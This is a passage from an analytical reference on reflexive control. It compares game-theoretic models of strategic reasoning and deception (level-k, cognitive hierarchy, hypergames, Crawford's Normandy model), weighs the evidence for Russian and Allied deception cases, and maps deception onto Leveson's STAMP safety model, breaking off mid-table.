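It is odd for a level-3 player to believe that everyone else is at level 2, since somebody who can imagine level 2 can also imagine level 1. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, a player believes that the others are spread over all the lower levels. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution:

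f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

Here τ is the average level. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below it but thinks nobody is at its own level or higher, so it believes that the share at level h is

f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1))

Novikov reports that estimates of τ are close to 1.5 in most games. That value gives the following shares and, for the two-thirds contest, the following numbers:

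| Level | Share of players | Number named |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 per cent | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33 per cent | 33 |
| 2 | 25 per cent | 27 |
| 3 | 13 per cent | 24 |
| 4 or more | 7 per cent | 22 to 23 |

A level-2 player, for example, believes that 40 per cent of the others are at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1. This player expects an average of 40 and names 27.

The predicted average for the whole group is 33.5, a little below the 37 that Nagel observed. A player at a very high level does well in this model, naming about 22, which is almost exactly two thirds of the predicted average. In a level-k model the same player would name a number near 0 and lose, because they would assume that everyone else reasons almost as deeply as they do.

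### Reflexive partitions

Korepanov and Novikov (2011) developed a Moscow version of these ideas in *Reflexive partitionings method in the models of collective behaviour and control*. They divide the players into groups by rank of reflexion and call this division a reflexive partition. Each player has its own, possibly mistaken, idea of the partition and makes its best response to the behaviour it expects from each group.

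Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy are special cases, which differ in what a player believes about the partition. Korepanov and Novikov also use a rule of their own, under which a player of rank k knows exactly who is at rank k − 2 or below and treats everyone else as rank k − 1. Suppose ten people play the two-thirds contest: two of rank 0, four of rank 1, three of rank 2 and one of rank 3. A rank-2 player would see the other nine as follows, ignoring the small effect of its own number on the average:

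| Rule | Thinks are rank 0 | Thinks are rank 1 | Number it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k | 0 | 9 | 22 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 3 | 6 | 26 |
| Korepanov and Novikov | 2 | 7 | 25 |

Two of the nine are rank 0, four are rank 1, two are rank 2 and one is rank 3. Under all three rules, the player cannot imagine anyone as sophisticated as itself.

The Moscow researchers call the resulting set of choices a reflexive equilibrium. It always exists, because the theorist can work upwards from rank 0. But the players' choices are usually not best responses to what the others actually do, so a player who saw the results would often want to choose differently.

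Predictions depend heavily on what rank-0 players are assumed to do, since every higher rank builds on it. Novikov and colleagues report that better assumptions about rank 0, such as that these players avoid the worst possible outcome instead of choosing at random, greatly improve predictions. Predictions also improve if the model assumes that players sometimes make mistakes, and that they make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff.

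### Hypergames

In all these models, the players agree about the rules and payoffs. Hypergames, which the British operational researcher Peter Bennett introduced in 1977, drop that assumption. A hypergame is a set of games, one for each player. Each player's game consists of the participants the player knows of and the actions and preferences the player thinks they have. Each player chooses using their own version, and the combined choices may produce an outcome that is missing from every player's version.

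Bennett and Malcolm Dando applied the idea to the fall of France in 1940. French commanders expected the main German attack to come through Belgium and thought that the wooded hills of the Ardennes would hold up a large armoured force. They sent their best mobile armies into Belgium, and the German tanks came through the Ardennes and reached the Channel behind them in ten days. The following table shows what Germany might gain, again with invented numbers:

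| Main German attack | French armies advance into Belgium | French armies stay in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Through Belgium | 2 | 3 |
| Against the Maginot Line | 1 | 0 |
| Through the Ardennes | 9 | 4 |

The French version of the game has only the top two rows. In that version, Germany does better by attacking through Belgium whatever the French do, so the French advance into Belgium and expect to lose 2. The German version has all three rows, and the Ardennes is Germany's best route whatever the French do, so Germany attacks there and France loses 9. If the French commanders had seen the bottom row, they would have kept their armies in reserve and lost 4.

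A hypergame describes how two players' views of a game differ, but not how the difference arose. The French had formed their view of the Ardennes themselves, but the German attack on the Low Countries helped draw the French armies north. The hypergame's table would be the same if German agents had planted that view, so an analyst needs other evidence to decide whether a case is reflexive control.

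### What each model counts

These models all have levels or layers, but the numbers mean different things.

| Model | What it counts | What a player may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lefebvre's polynomials | Pictures of the other side's pictures | What the other side sees |
| Awareness structures | Layers of belief about the world | What the others believe |
| Level-k and cognitive hierarchy | Steps of best response | How far the others reason |
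| Hypergames | Versions of the game | Which actions and payoffs exist |

Some concepts translate easily between these frameworks. Leonenko's degrees of reflex are the levels of a level-k model, with the added condition that the opponent really is one step behind. A basic hypergame corresponds to Lefebvre's T + Tx + Ty, in which each side sees the situation and neither considers what the other sees. If the Germans knew that the French had ruled out the Ardennes, they also had a Tyx, and the analyst needs a second-level hypergame, in which at least one player knows that their versions of the game differ.

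Hypergames are also close to reflexive games, but Novikov points out that they lack the tree of phantom agents. The players in a standard reflexive game, however, agree on which actions are available. A theorist could still represent the French mistake in such a game by having the French believe that an attack through the Ardennes would gain nothing. The French would make the same decision, though a general who underrates a route is easier to correct than one who has never thought of it.

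The number of best-response steps a player reasons through does not determine how many layers of belief it has about the world. Nagel's subjects all understood the rules correctly but reasoned to different depths. Firm 2 in the duopoly had a false belief two layers deep and reasoned all the way to an equilibrium.

This difference affects whether a planted premise works. Suppose firm 2 expects firm 1 to repeat last season's output of 4 units. When firm 2 finds the false sales forecast, it learns that firm 1 supposedly believes demand is 18, but it doesn't work out how firm 1 would act on that belief, so it makes 4 units as before. To influence firm 2, firm 1 has to change the output firm 2 observes, for instance by making 6 units one season so that firm 2 makes 3 the next.

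Novikov and colleagues combine the two kinds of reasoning in one tree, where every real or imagined player has both a belief about the world and a limited depth of thought. A branch ends at a player who has no beliefs about the others, and the length of the longest branch determines the rank. The method suits small groups, because the theorist has to spell out what every player thinks.

Researchers in both traditions conclude that about two steps of reasoning usually matter, but Novikov notes that they mean different things by this. The Moscow theorems show when deeper reasoning would be useless even to a perfect reasoner, while the economists' figures are estimates of how many steps people actually take.

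### Does the higher rank win?

Leonenko thought that the side with the higher degree of reflex has the better chance of winning. A simplified version of the Normandy decision allows a test. The Allies attack Calais or Normandy, and the Germans can guard only one of them. *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, a set of lecture slides, gives the Allies these payoffs, with the Germans losing whatever the Allies gain:

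| | Germans guard Calais | Germans guard Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | −1 | 2 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | −1 |

An undefended Calais is worth more because it is closer to England. A rank-0 attacker therefore goes to Calais without considering the defender. A rank-1 defender expects this and guards Calais. A rank-2 attacker expects that and goes to Normandy, and a rank-3 defender guards Normandy. A rank-4 attacker returns to Calais, and a rank-5 defender guards it. The next table shows who wins when any of these attackers meets any of these defenders:

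| | Rank-1 defender | Rank-3 defender | Rank-5 defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-0 attacker | Defender | Attacker | Defender |
| Rank-2 attacker | Attacker | Defender | Attacker |
| Rank-4 attacker | Defender | Attacker | Defender |

The higher rank wins six of the nine contests. It wins whenever it is one or five ranks ahead and loses whenever it is three ahead. For example, the rank-4 attacker loses because it goes to Calais, which the rank-1 defender is guarding for a much simpler reason. If the table included many more ranks, the higher rank would win only about half the time.

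So the advantage comes from judging the opponent's rank correctly. Being one step ahead can help in other settings too. Novikov and colleagues describe simulations in which a group of objects moves toward a target past sensors that may destroy them. Objects that predicted the others' next moves survived more often than those that did not, and groups containing some of them did slightly better.

An attacker who is unsure of the defender's rank can still estimate the probability that the Germans are guarding Calais. With the payoffs above, Normandy is the better choice if that probability is over 60 per cent. An attacker who cannot estimate it can choose at random, with a 40 per cent chance of going to Calais. This gains 0.2 on average whichever place the Germans guard, so the defender cannot reduce it by reasoning further. The strategy is a randomised form of the principle of guaranteed results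 that Lefebvre's critics recommended in 1963.

The starting point matters as much as the number of steps. If a rank-0 attacker preferred Normandy, every choice in the chain would reverse. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, note that researchers usually assume random choice at level 0 but sometimes assume a preference for whatever stands out. If level 0 chooses at random, the level-1 and level-2 defenders both guard Calais, while those at levels 3 and 4 guard Normandy. In the experiments Crawford and colleagues survey, most people take one to three steps. An attacker who knew only this would have some reason to choose Normandy.

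### Can anyone tell an opponent's rank?

Knowing how people reason on average is less useful against one particular general, so an initiator would like to infer his level from a few decisions and use it to predict the next one. Georganas, Healy and Weber had the same people play different families of games and found that a person's level in one family did not predict their level in another. If this holds outside the laboratory, a general's rank is not a fixed trait, and an initiator should study how he has behaved in similar situations rather than how clever he seems.

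The situation also affects how deeply people reason. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) studied people deciding whether to reveal private information that others will use to judge them. Suppose four sellers have goods worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and buyers pay the same price for every good whose value is unrevealed, equal to the average value of those goods. If nobody reveals, the price is 2.5, so the sellers with goods worth 3 and 4 gain by revealing. The price for the rest then falls to 1.5, and the seller with goods worth 2 should reveal too. But that seller will keep quiet if they don't anticipate what the others will do.

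In experiments of this type, too many people withhold information, and a level-k model fits the pattern. Benndorf and colleagues found that people disclosed more when they decided one after another, because they could see the earlier steps instead of having to imagine them. An initiator who wants a target to follow a long chain of reasoning might do well to reveal the premises one at a time. Garbo's message supplied the conclusion as well.

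### Lying to opponents who reason only so far

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, asked why the Allies pretended to attack Calais and landed in Normandy rather than the reverse. Standard game theory has trouble explaining why they would lie at all. In a game of pure conflict, if the Germans moved their troops in response to Allied messages, the Allies would send whichever message helped them most, so rational Germans would ignore every message. An earlier model by Kenneth Hendricks and Preston McAfee allowed for deception, using costly and unreliable signals, but treated the two landing places as identical.

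In Crawford's game, the Allies send a message about where they will attack, and sending it does not affect payoffs. The Allies then choose where to attack, and the Germans choose where to defend. The Allies gain *a* if they attack an unguarded Calais, where *a* is greater than 1. They gain 1 if they attack an unguarded Normandy, and nothing if the Germans guard the place the Allies attack.

Some players on each side are "Mortal", meaning they reason only a fixed number of steps. A level-0 German believes the message, a level-1 attacker expects this and lies, a level-1 German expects the lie and assumes the opposite, and so on. At every level, a Mortal German either believes the message (a Believer) or assumes the opposite (an Inverter), and a Mortal attacker is either a Truthteller or a Liar. Mortal attackers who choose their message strategically, whether true or false, expect it to mislead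 the Germans, so they attack Calais, the better prize. Attackers who simply tell the truth also attack Calais, after announcing it.

The remaining players are "Sophisticated". They know how common each type is and choose the best response to the whole mixture. If Believers outnumber Inverters, a Sophisticated attacker has two promising plans:

- Announce Normandy and attack Calais. This fools only the Believers and gains a times their share.
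- Announce Calais and attack Normandy. This gains the combined share of Believers and Sophisticated Germans, because both guard Calais.

The slides of Crawford (2001) use a = 1.4. The table applies that value to two invented populations of Germans:

| Believers | Inverters | Sophisticated | Gain from attacking Calais | Gain from attacking Normandy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 15% | 40% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
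| 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.80 |

In general, attacking Normandy is better when a times the share of Believers plus the share of Inverters is less than 1. If there are three times as many Believers as Inverters, attacking Normandy is better only if Believers make up less than 58 per cent.

The Sophisticated Germans guard Calais because most attackers are Mortal and will attack there. Suppose that 60 per cent of attackers are Liars, 20 per cent Truthtellers and 20 per cent Sophisticated. An announcement of Calais is equally likely to come from a Truthteller, who will attack Calais, or a Sophisticated attacker, who will attack Normandy. A wrong guess loses the Germans 1.4 if the attack comes at Calais and 1 if it comes in Normandy, so they do better to guard Calais. With three times as many Liars as Truthtellers, this remains true as long as fewer than 26 per cent of attackers are Sophisticated.

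Crawford's model therefore predicts a feint at the obvious place and an attack at the less valuable one if Sophisticated attackers are rare and Believers are not too common. When Sophisticated players are common on both sides, they choose unpredictably, and everyone's average payoff is the same as it would be without messages, about 0.58 for the attacker. Crawford suggests that sophistication would tend to spread until it no longer gave an advantage, which would let both kinds of player survive.

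The model fits the events of 1944, but Crawford built it with them in mind, so the fit is weak evidence. He judged the shares of each type plausible but did not measure them among German commanders. His attacker sends only one message, whereas Fortitude was a long series of messages that the Allies could adjust after reading the German reaction.

Novikov calls strategic deception of this kind almost exactly the subject of Lefebvre's reflexive control. This description fits the Believers, who guard Calais because of the message. A Sophisticated German would have guarded Calais whatever the message was, so the lie did not steer him, even though he ended up in the wrong place. The real German command had concentrated on the Pas-de-Calais before Fortitude began, so the deception may not have steered it either.

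Lefebvre's initiator also needs a model of one particular opponent, while Crawford's needs only a rough idea of how common each type is. Crawford's approach is therefore more practical against a stranger, but it fails if the stranger is an Inverter, who hears "Calais" and guards Normandy.

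## Is reflexive control a theory or a loose name for deception?

A theory of deception should predict what a target will do in given circumstances, so that events can prove it wrong. Sceptics doubt that reflexive control does this. They say Lefebvre's early algebra predicts no choices and the military texts only list ruses. They also say that authors label their cases after the fact, leave out the failures, and confuse the idea with "hybrid war". If they are right on every point, "reflexive control" is just an impressive name for the deception armies have always practised.

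### The sceptics' points and the replies

The sceptics are right about the early algebra, which has no payoffs and no rule for getting from beliefs to actions. Two later pieces of mathematics, Lefebvre's decision equations and the Moscow school's informational equilibrium, fill that gap by turning a description of the target into a choice, or a short list of possible choices. Saíz Lasheras, who is scathing about most Western writing on the subject, defends the concept on these grounds, but only for limited decisions. He thinks nobody could seriously apply it to a whole conflict between states, because tiny initial differences would lead to very different results.

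But the mathematics is not evidence that the officers' methods work. Ionov, Leonenko and Komov published their best-known articles years before the first full account of the Moscow theory, and they listed methods for a commander to try without explaining when those methods would work.

Those lists do read like catalogues of ruses. Thomas reports that Ionov's even includes the Trojan Horse, and Leonenko accepted that commanders had practised reflexive control intuitively long before anyone named it. Garvin (2017) offers the best defence of the theory, arguing that military analysts too often concentrate on the information their own leaders need and that reflexive control makes them study how the adversary decides. For instance, a defender who knows that the enemy general takes heavy defences as a sign of valuable ground will not use dummy guns to deter him. Still, Dudley Clarke drew the same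 lesson from experience in the 1940s, so planners can learn it without Lefebvre's theory.

The complaint about labelling applies to most of the recent cases. De Kievit, for example, sorts Russia's actions before and during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine under his twelve mechanisms. He counts Vladimir Putin's July 2021 essay on the historical unity of Russians and Ukrainians as division, because it might have discouraged Ukrainians from volunteering to fight, and as distraction, because it mentions the Donbas region six times. With twelve mechanisms available, almost any hostile act will fit at least one.

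An operation can be correctly described as reflexive control even if the label was applied afterward. Nobody in 1944 had heard of reflexive control, but the Allies' records show which German decision they wanted before they got it. For the Russian cases, such records are mostly missing. Thomas mentions a representative of President Yeltsin's administration who told a Moscow conference that the Kremlin pays attention to reflexive processes when it makes decisions. That is some evidence of interest in the idea, but not of any particular operation.

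Several authors do report failures. De Kievit concludes that Russia's methods mostly failed in 2022, but says this is no reason to dismiss the theory, since Ukrainians may have become more alert after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 and Russia will probably learn from its mistakes. He may be right about both, but a theory can't be tested if successes support it and failures never count against it. If Russia attempted forty deceptions that had no effect, and the targets did what Russia wanted half the time anyway, a writer who collected only the apparent successes would still find twenty.

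Giles and colleagues give more weight to failure in their Canadian report. In conclusions that Saíz Lasheras quotes, they describe reflexive control as fragile, hard to separate from ordinary deception, and fairly easy to counter once the target knows about it. They advise Canada's forces against most uses of it.

The confusion with hybrid war can be traced to 2014, when the British analyst Mark Galeotti published a blog post about a "Gerasimov doctrine", named after the Russian chief of the general staff. Other writers took it for an official Russian plan. In 2018 Galeotti apologised and wrote that no such doctrine existed, but the phrase had already spread. *Putin's Information Warfare in Ukraine* (Snegovaya, 2015) ties reflexive control to both "Gerasimov's doctrine" and hybrid warfare. A paper from the NATO Defense College combines reflexive control with the Soviet theory of deep operations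 and calls the result "non-linear warfare". The Carnegie Endowment's *No Water's Edge* expresses doubt that Russia has any unified theory of information warfare.

Commentators' mistakes do not make the original concept vague. Kolesnyk, an analyst who objects to such mistakes, treats reflexive control as one tool within the much broader field of information warfare. Thomas found in a 2019 survey that Russian analysts have defined the term in much the same way over the years. However, Kamphuis (2018) reports Keir Giles's remark that Russian sources no longer commonly use the phrase and have partly replaced it with "perception management".

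The confusion does harm when it leads writers to drop part of the definition. *Reflexive Control and Cognitive Vulnerability in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* applies the term to the American public, even though it says Russia did not rely on a deep understanding of that public. Russia could have used trial and error instead, but that claim needs evidence that it kept the messages that worked and dropped the rest. The Institute for the Study of War's 2025 *A Primer on Russian Cognitive Warfare* says that reflexive control depends on triggering "a reflex or a reaction". Lefebvre meant nearly the opposite, because the target in his theory thinks the decision through.

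The sceptics are therefore right about much of the literature, because the military lists are advice that nobody has tested as a theory. But the idea itself has a usable definition and some mathematics that makes predictions.

### Four familiar examples

Writers who want to show that reflexive control works tend to repeat a few stories, most of which appear in Thomas's 2004 article.

The story of the fake Soviet missiles comes from one article, "Parade of Fakes", published in a Moscow newspaper in 1999. If the article is right, the parades were a real attempt at reflexive control, backed by forged evidence. But it is unclear whether they helped the Soviet Union, because a Western government that believed in huge new missiles might have built more missiles of its own instead of wasting money on copying the Soviet ones.

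The account of an attempt at reflexive control during the 1993 parliament siege also has a single source, an Interior Ministry lieutenant who spoke to Thomas in Moscow in 1994. The staged conversation was supposedly between two officers of the lieutenant's own ministry. Thomas writes that the forces "reputedly" used reflexive control, against Yeltsin's explicit orders. A recording of the broadcast, or testimony from someone who heard it inside the building, would make the account much stronger.

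The Sarajevo example is weaker still. In August 1995 a mortar shell killed dozens of people at a market in the city, which Bosnian Serb forces were besieging. NATO began bombing those forces two days later. Andrei Demurenko, a Russian colonel who was chief of staff of the Sarajevo sector, believed somebody had staged the incident to mislead decision-makers, and called it an excellent example of reflexive control. Thomas cites an analysis of the crater and says that an American and a Canadian officer supported Demurenko. But Demurenko said he was not claiming that the Serbs were innocent, and Thomas names no other culprit. The UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found in 2007 that Bosnian Serb forces had fired the shell. If so, NATO did not act on a false premise, and the example shows only that a Russian officer alleged reflexive control.

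The Russian belief that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, was a ploy to exhaust the Soviet economy also rests on allegation, but it at least includes an initiator, a premise (exaggerated American progress) and a decision (to spend more). To support it, a historian would need American papers showing that this was the aim and Soviet papers showing that the programme caused spending that would not have happened otherwise, but Thomas cites neither. He adds that some Russians later suspected that the idea of information warfare was another American trick to make them overspend. By that standard, a rival's lead in any expensive field could count as reflexive control.

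Thomas mentions a better example only in passing. During the Kosovo war of 1999, Yugoslav forces set out fake targets and NATO aircraft attacked them. NATO made the decision the Yugoslavs obviously wanted. But decoys are among the oldest tricks in war, so the example does little to show that armies need Lefebvre's theory.

### Has Russia steered Western decisions about Ukraine?

The largest claims for reflexive control concern the war in Ukraine. Snegovaya argued that Moscow had used it since early 2014 to keep the United States and its European allies largely passive. Soldiers without insignia hid Russia's role in Crimea, and the Kremlin kept quiet about its goals, which let Western leaders hope that it wanted little. Nuclear threats and flights through other countries' airspace made resistance look dangerous.

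But Snegovaya concedes that these leaders mostly wanted to stay out of the conflict anyway, and that the techniques would have failed against leaders determined to stop Russia. Historians have the same difficulty with the German army at Calais, which might have stayed there without any deception. Snegovaya also calls the results mixed, because Russia did not change what most people in the West thought of its actions.

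The Institute for the Study of War, which published Snegovaya's report, went further in its own 2025 primer, arguing that the Kremlin plants premises, such as the inevitability of a Russian victory, and lets Western governments reason from them to conclusions that suit Russia. In its account, Russia made nuclear threats in autumn 2022 to delay deliveries of tanks, and the West's slowness gave Russia time to build defences and call up more men. More threats the following spring drew Western governments into a long discussion of which weapons they could safely send.

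In an essay on how Russia misjudged Ukraine, Wadenstrom makes a more careful version of this claim. The threats did not persuade the West to accept Russia's view of the war, and aid continued. But fear of escalation affected how and when the aid arrived and what restrictions came with it.

That seems likely, but it doesn't show how much the threats added. Governments would have worried about a war with a nuclear power even if Moscow had said nothing. They also had limited stocks, crews to train and voters to consider. And a threat that Russia might have carried out is a real penalty rather than a planted belief. The Institute points out that Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and that no nuclear attack followed, which suggests that Russia had been bluffing about that line. It is weaker evidence about the others. A warning with a one in ten chance of being serious will usually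 come to nothing, but a sensible government may still heed it.

The Institute's standard of success is also very low. It says Russia mainly wants its opponents to do nothing. Governments do little about most foreign wars, so on this standard ordinary caution looks like a Russian achievement. The Institute can credit Russia with some influence even when a threat clearly fails. In 2015 the Russian ambassador to Sweden threatened "military countermeasures" if the country joined NATO. Swedish support for joining rose, and Sweden eventually joined. The Institute counts this as a failure but adds that the threats affected the Swedish debate because members of parliament kept discussing possible retaliation, which they would surely have done anyway.

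It also gives the example of Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. It says Russia persuaded Germany to build the pipeline against Europe's interests. But Germany expected to get gas from it, and offering a real benefit is closer to bribery than to planting a premise. The example would be stronger with evidence that Russia misled German officials about the risks.

Newer academic work has not filled the gap. Mitrakiev and Dimitrov (2024), in *The Need for Emotional Cues Analysis in OSINT in Countering Reflexive Control*, credit Russia's use of the method with "varying but notable effectiveness", but they also write that academics have still not analysed it rigorously, which leaves little basis for judging its effectiveness. *Countering Online Propaganda and Extremism* describes claims about Russian interference as largely "informed speculation" without a credible framework to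 validate them, and then turns to reflexive control theory for help. The theory can explain how one state might steer another, but showing that this happened requires evidence about particular decisions.

Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, is the most careful of the sceptics. She finds that the belief in Russia's mastery of information warfare, including reflexive control, did not come from serious research into its effects. The studies she cites that did look for effects, including Snegovaya's report, found them limited and hard to measure.

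Renz also explains why the West overestimated Russian strength. Politicians and commentators had ignored the Russian army for two decades, and after Crimea they overcorrected. This mistake may have affected a decision. An American senator implied that Washington would have armed Ukraine sooner and more heavily if it had known how weak the Russian army was, though Renz notes that this is difficult to verify. Russia encouraged the overestimate by showing off its weapons, but it was reinforcing a mistake that Western commentators were already making, much as Egypt reinforced Israel's mistake in 1973.

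### Russia's mistake in 2022

In February 2022 the Kremlin expected to replace the Ukrainian government quickly and with little resistance. De Kievit notes that riot police travelled with the front-line units, apparently to control crowds in a captured Kyiv. Putin appealed to the Ukrainian army on video, Russian generals contacted their Ukrainian counterparts, and automated accounts texted junior officers. They all urged the Ukrainian military to overthrow its government or at least not to fight, but the army fought.

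Reflexive control requires the initiator to know how its target decides, but Russia had spent years studying Ukraine and still misjudged it. This is a problem for the view that Russia is a master of reflexive control. Wadenstrom suggests that Russia misjudged Ukraine partly because the security service that built up its network of collaborators there also reported on how well the network was doing. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the Kremlin had probably come to believe its own propaganda that Ukraine was not a real nation.

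The mistake doesn't prove that Russia misjudges everyone, since it is easier to guess that an American president fears nuclear war than to guess whether a Ukrainian colonel will change sides. It is also uncertain whether the false picture caused the invasion. *Russia's security ultimatum to the West (2026)*, a comment from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, argues that Putin would apparently have gone ahead even if he had known about all the difficulties. If so, the misjudgement explains why Russia sent riot police into battle, but not why it invaded.

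De Kievit finds one partial success. Before the invasion, Russia explained its troop movements as exercises, kept drawing attention to the Donbas and sent amphibious ships from the Baltic towards the Black Sea in full view of NATO. Ukraine's best units stayed near the Donbas, and Russian troops around Kyiv outnumbered the defenders twelve to one. But Ukraine had been fighting in the Donbas for eight years, so it already had good reason to keep its best units there. American and British intelligence agencies watched the same build-up and correctly predicted a full-scale invasion.

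### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start by naming the decision the target is meant to make, before the target makes it. For past wars, the initiator's plans may record that decision. For a current war, an analyst can publish a forecast saying which government Russia is trying to influence, what it wants that government to do, and by when. The Institute for the Study of War considers Russia's information campaigns predictable because their aims have not changed for years, so its analysts should be able to make such forecasts. "Weakening the West's will" would be too vague, but one of the Institute's own examples is more specific. In the winter of 2023, Russia and Belarus held small exercises near the Ukrainian border amid rumours of an attack. The Institute thinks Russia wanted Ukraine to keep troops in the north instead of preparing them for its own summer offensive. Somebody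 with access to Ukrainian records could check whether those troops stayed.

Historians must next trace the premise from the initiator to the decision. Garbo's message of June 1944 is a good model because they can follow it to Hitler's headquarters and compare it with the orders issued from there. For Western aid to Ukraine, a historian would want minutes in which officials cite a Russian warning as their reason for waiting, and a record of what they thought before they heard it. Memoirs will be less reliable, since a former minister may prefer to blame Russian manipulation for a delay that had other causes.

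A test also needs a comparison case to show what the target would have done without the planted premise. Russia's warnings might not be the reason allies took longer to send the weapons it had warned about than those it had not mentioned. Russia has most reason to warn about the most powerful weapons, and allies would hesitate longest over those anyway. It would be better to compare governments with similar stocks and politics that received different warnings about the same weapon. The analyst would have to list every warning, including those that everyone ignored.

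Passing such a test would show that a deception worked, but not that reflexive control is more than a name for deception. To test that, several hundred officers could play the attacker in the weak-flank game against three groups of planners. One group would use no deception, another would have ordinary training in deception, and the third would also learn to model how the attacker decides. Before the game, each planner using deception would write down the decision they wanted the attacker to make. Suppose 30 per cent of attackers go south with no deception and 50 per cent do so against planners with the ordinary training. If the third group also gets 50 per cent, Lefebvre's idea has added nothing to what deceivers already knew, but if it gets 70 per cent, the idea is useful in its own right. Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this.

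## Reflexive control as corruption of the process model in STAMP

Safety engineers also study controllers that act on a false picture of the process they control, although in most of their cases nobody intended to deceive anyone. STAMP, Nancy Leveson's accident model, includes a standard diagram of such a controller. Fitting reflexive control into this diagram shows which part of a decision each kind of deception changes, and what an analyst has to add when whoever supplies the feedback has their own reasons for what they report.

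### How STAMP explains an accident

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) treats safety as a problem of control, and her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) develops the idea. Every system has safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and accidents happen when the system's controls fail to enforce them. Older methods instead trace an accident back through a chain of failures, such as a tank that corrodes, weakens and bursts.

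The Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed in 1999, illustrates the parts of the model. Its constraint was not to hit the surface too hard. The controller was the onboard software, which could shut down the descent engines as one of its control actions and received feedback from sensors on the landing legs. The software's process model, its internal picture of what it controlled, recorded whether the craft had landed. Its control algorithm, the rule that turns this picture into commands, cut the engines as soon as the model showed a landing. According to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and John Thomas, 2018), the legs produced a false signal as they unfolded, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the ground. No part had broken, and the signal was normal for such legs, but the engineers had left it out of the software's requirements.

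Larger systems have several such loops, one above another. Air traffic controllers direct a flight crew, the crew commands the aircraft's automation, and the automation operates the brakes, so the automation is both a controller and a controlled process. Each level constrains the level below and receives feedback from it.

STPA, a hazard analysis based on STAMP, applies this diagram before an accident happens. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the controllers, commands and feedback. Next, the analyst works out how each command could be unsafe, and finally why a controller might give it. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

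1. The controller does not give it when the system needs it.
2. The controller gives it when it causes a hazard.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long.

The reason is often a process model that does not match reality. Feedback may be false, late or missing, or the controller may misread or ignore correct feedback. The model may also have been wrong from the start or become wrong later. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes a chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands where everyone believed that a catalyst could not react with the liquid used to warm the reactor. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. The reactor exploded in 2014. Israel's Concept had gone out of date in much the same way before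 the 1973 war.

### A false report at Walkerton

*Engineering a Safer World* also analyses an accident in which a person supplied the false feedback. In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from manure into a well at Walkerton, a small town in Ontario. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill.

On 17 May a laboratory told Stan Koebel, who managed the town's water utility, that water samples contained *E. coli*. Two days later, officials from the regional health unit, who were investigating an outbreak of illness, asked him whether anything was wrong with the water. He said he thought it was "okay". He kept reassuring them, and they told the public that the water was safe. They did not advise people to boil it until 21 May. O'Connor (2002), the judge who led the official inquiry, found in *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* that an honest answer on 19 May would have led the health unit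 to issue that advice the same day and prevented 300 to 400 illnesses.

In STAMP's terms, the health unit was a controller, and its control action, the warning, came too late. Its process model was wrong partly because Koebel lied and partly because other feedback was missing. The laboratory regarded the results as confidential and sent them only to its client, the utility. Earlier that year, a different laboratory had reported bacteria to the environment ministry five times, but the ministry had not told the local medical officer. The health unit also had its own reasons to doubt the water was to blame, since *E. coli* spreads most often through meat and some patients lived outside the town.

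Koebel's lie resembles reflexive control, but the late warning was probably a side effect of his attempt to hide how he ran the wells. O'Connor found that Koebel kept quiet because he had run another well without chlorine and did not want health officials to find out. That well was not the source of the outbreak. Koebel did not know that *E. coli* could kill, and he was adding extra chlorine to the system because he believed it would destroy any contamination.

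### Where each deception enters the loop

The following mapping between STAMP and reflexive control is this reference's own, not Leveson's or Lefebvre's. The examples use the defender with the weak northern flank.

| What the initiator supplies | Part of the target's loop that changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A false picture of the situation | Process model | Dummy guns in the north |
| A false picture of what the initiator expects | Process model, in its beliefs about other decision-makers | A planted report that the defender expects a northern attack |
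| A false doctrine | Control algorithm | A planted manual that forbids attacks without air cover |
| A new goal | Constraints and goals | Rumours that make a southern bridge seem worth more than the town behind it |
| A ready-made decision | Commands from the level above | A forged order from the attacker's headquarters |

How a target might recover depends on whether the deception corrupted a picture or a rule. A new photograph can correct a general who believes the dummy guns are real, but it will not help one who has accepted the planted manual, because he may see the northern flank accurately and still refuse to attack.

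The border between the process model and the control algorithm is not always clear. The process model of Leveson's simple thermostat contains the current temperature, the setting and perhaps a few laws about how the temperature changes. A belief about how the world responds, such as "tanks cannot cross those hills", therefore belongs in the process model, even if soldiers call it doctrine. It belongs in the control algorithm only if it prescribes an action for the commander.

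The mapping also changes how one might classify some methods. Reid lists creating a goal for the opponent as one kind of reflexive control, for instance by threatening a supply road. But an attacker normally already has a constraint to keep its army supplied. A false threat to the road changes the attacker's picture of the situation, and the attacker gives a new order because of the constraint it already had. The bridge is a better example of an induced goal because the attacker did not value it before.

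### Tracing a late mobilisation

A simplified version of Israel's problem in 1973 shows how the analysis works. A country has a small regular army and needs 48 hours to bring its reservists to the border. The loss to prevent is the loss of territory, and the hazard is that a neighbour attacks while only the regular troops hold the line. The controller is the cabinet, which can give the command "mobilise the reserves". That command can be unsafe in all four ways:

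| Type of unsafe command | What happens |
|---|---|
| Not given | The neighbour attacks and the cabinet never calls up the reserves |
| Given when harmful | No attack is coming, and the call-up disrupts the economy or provokes a war |
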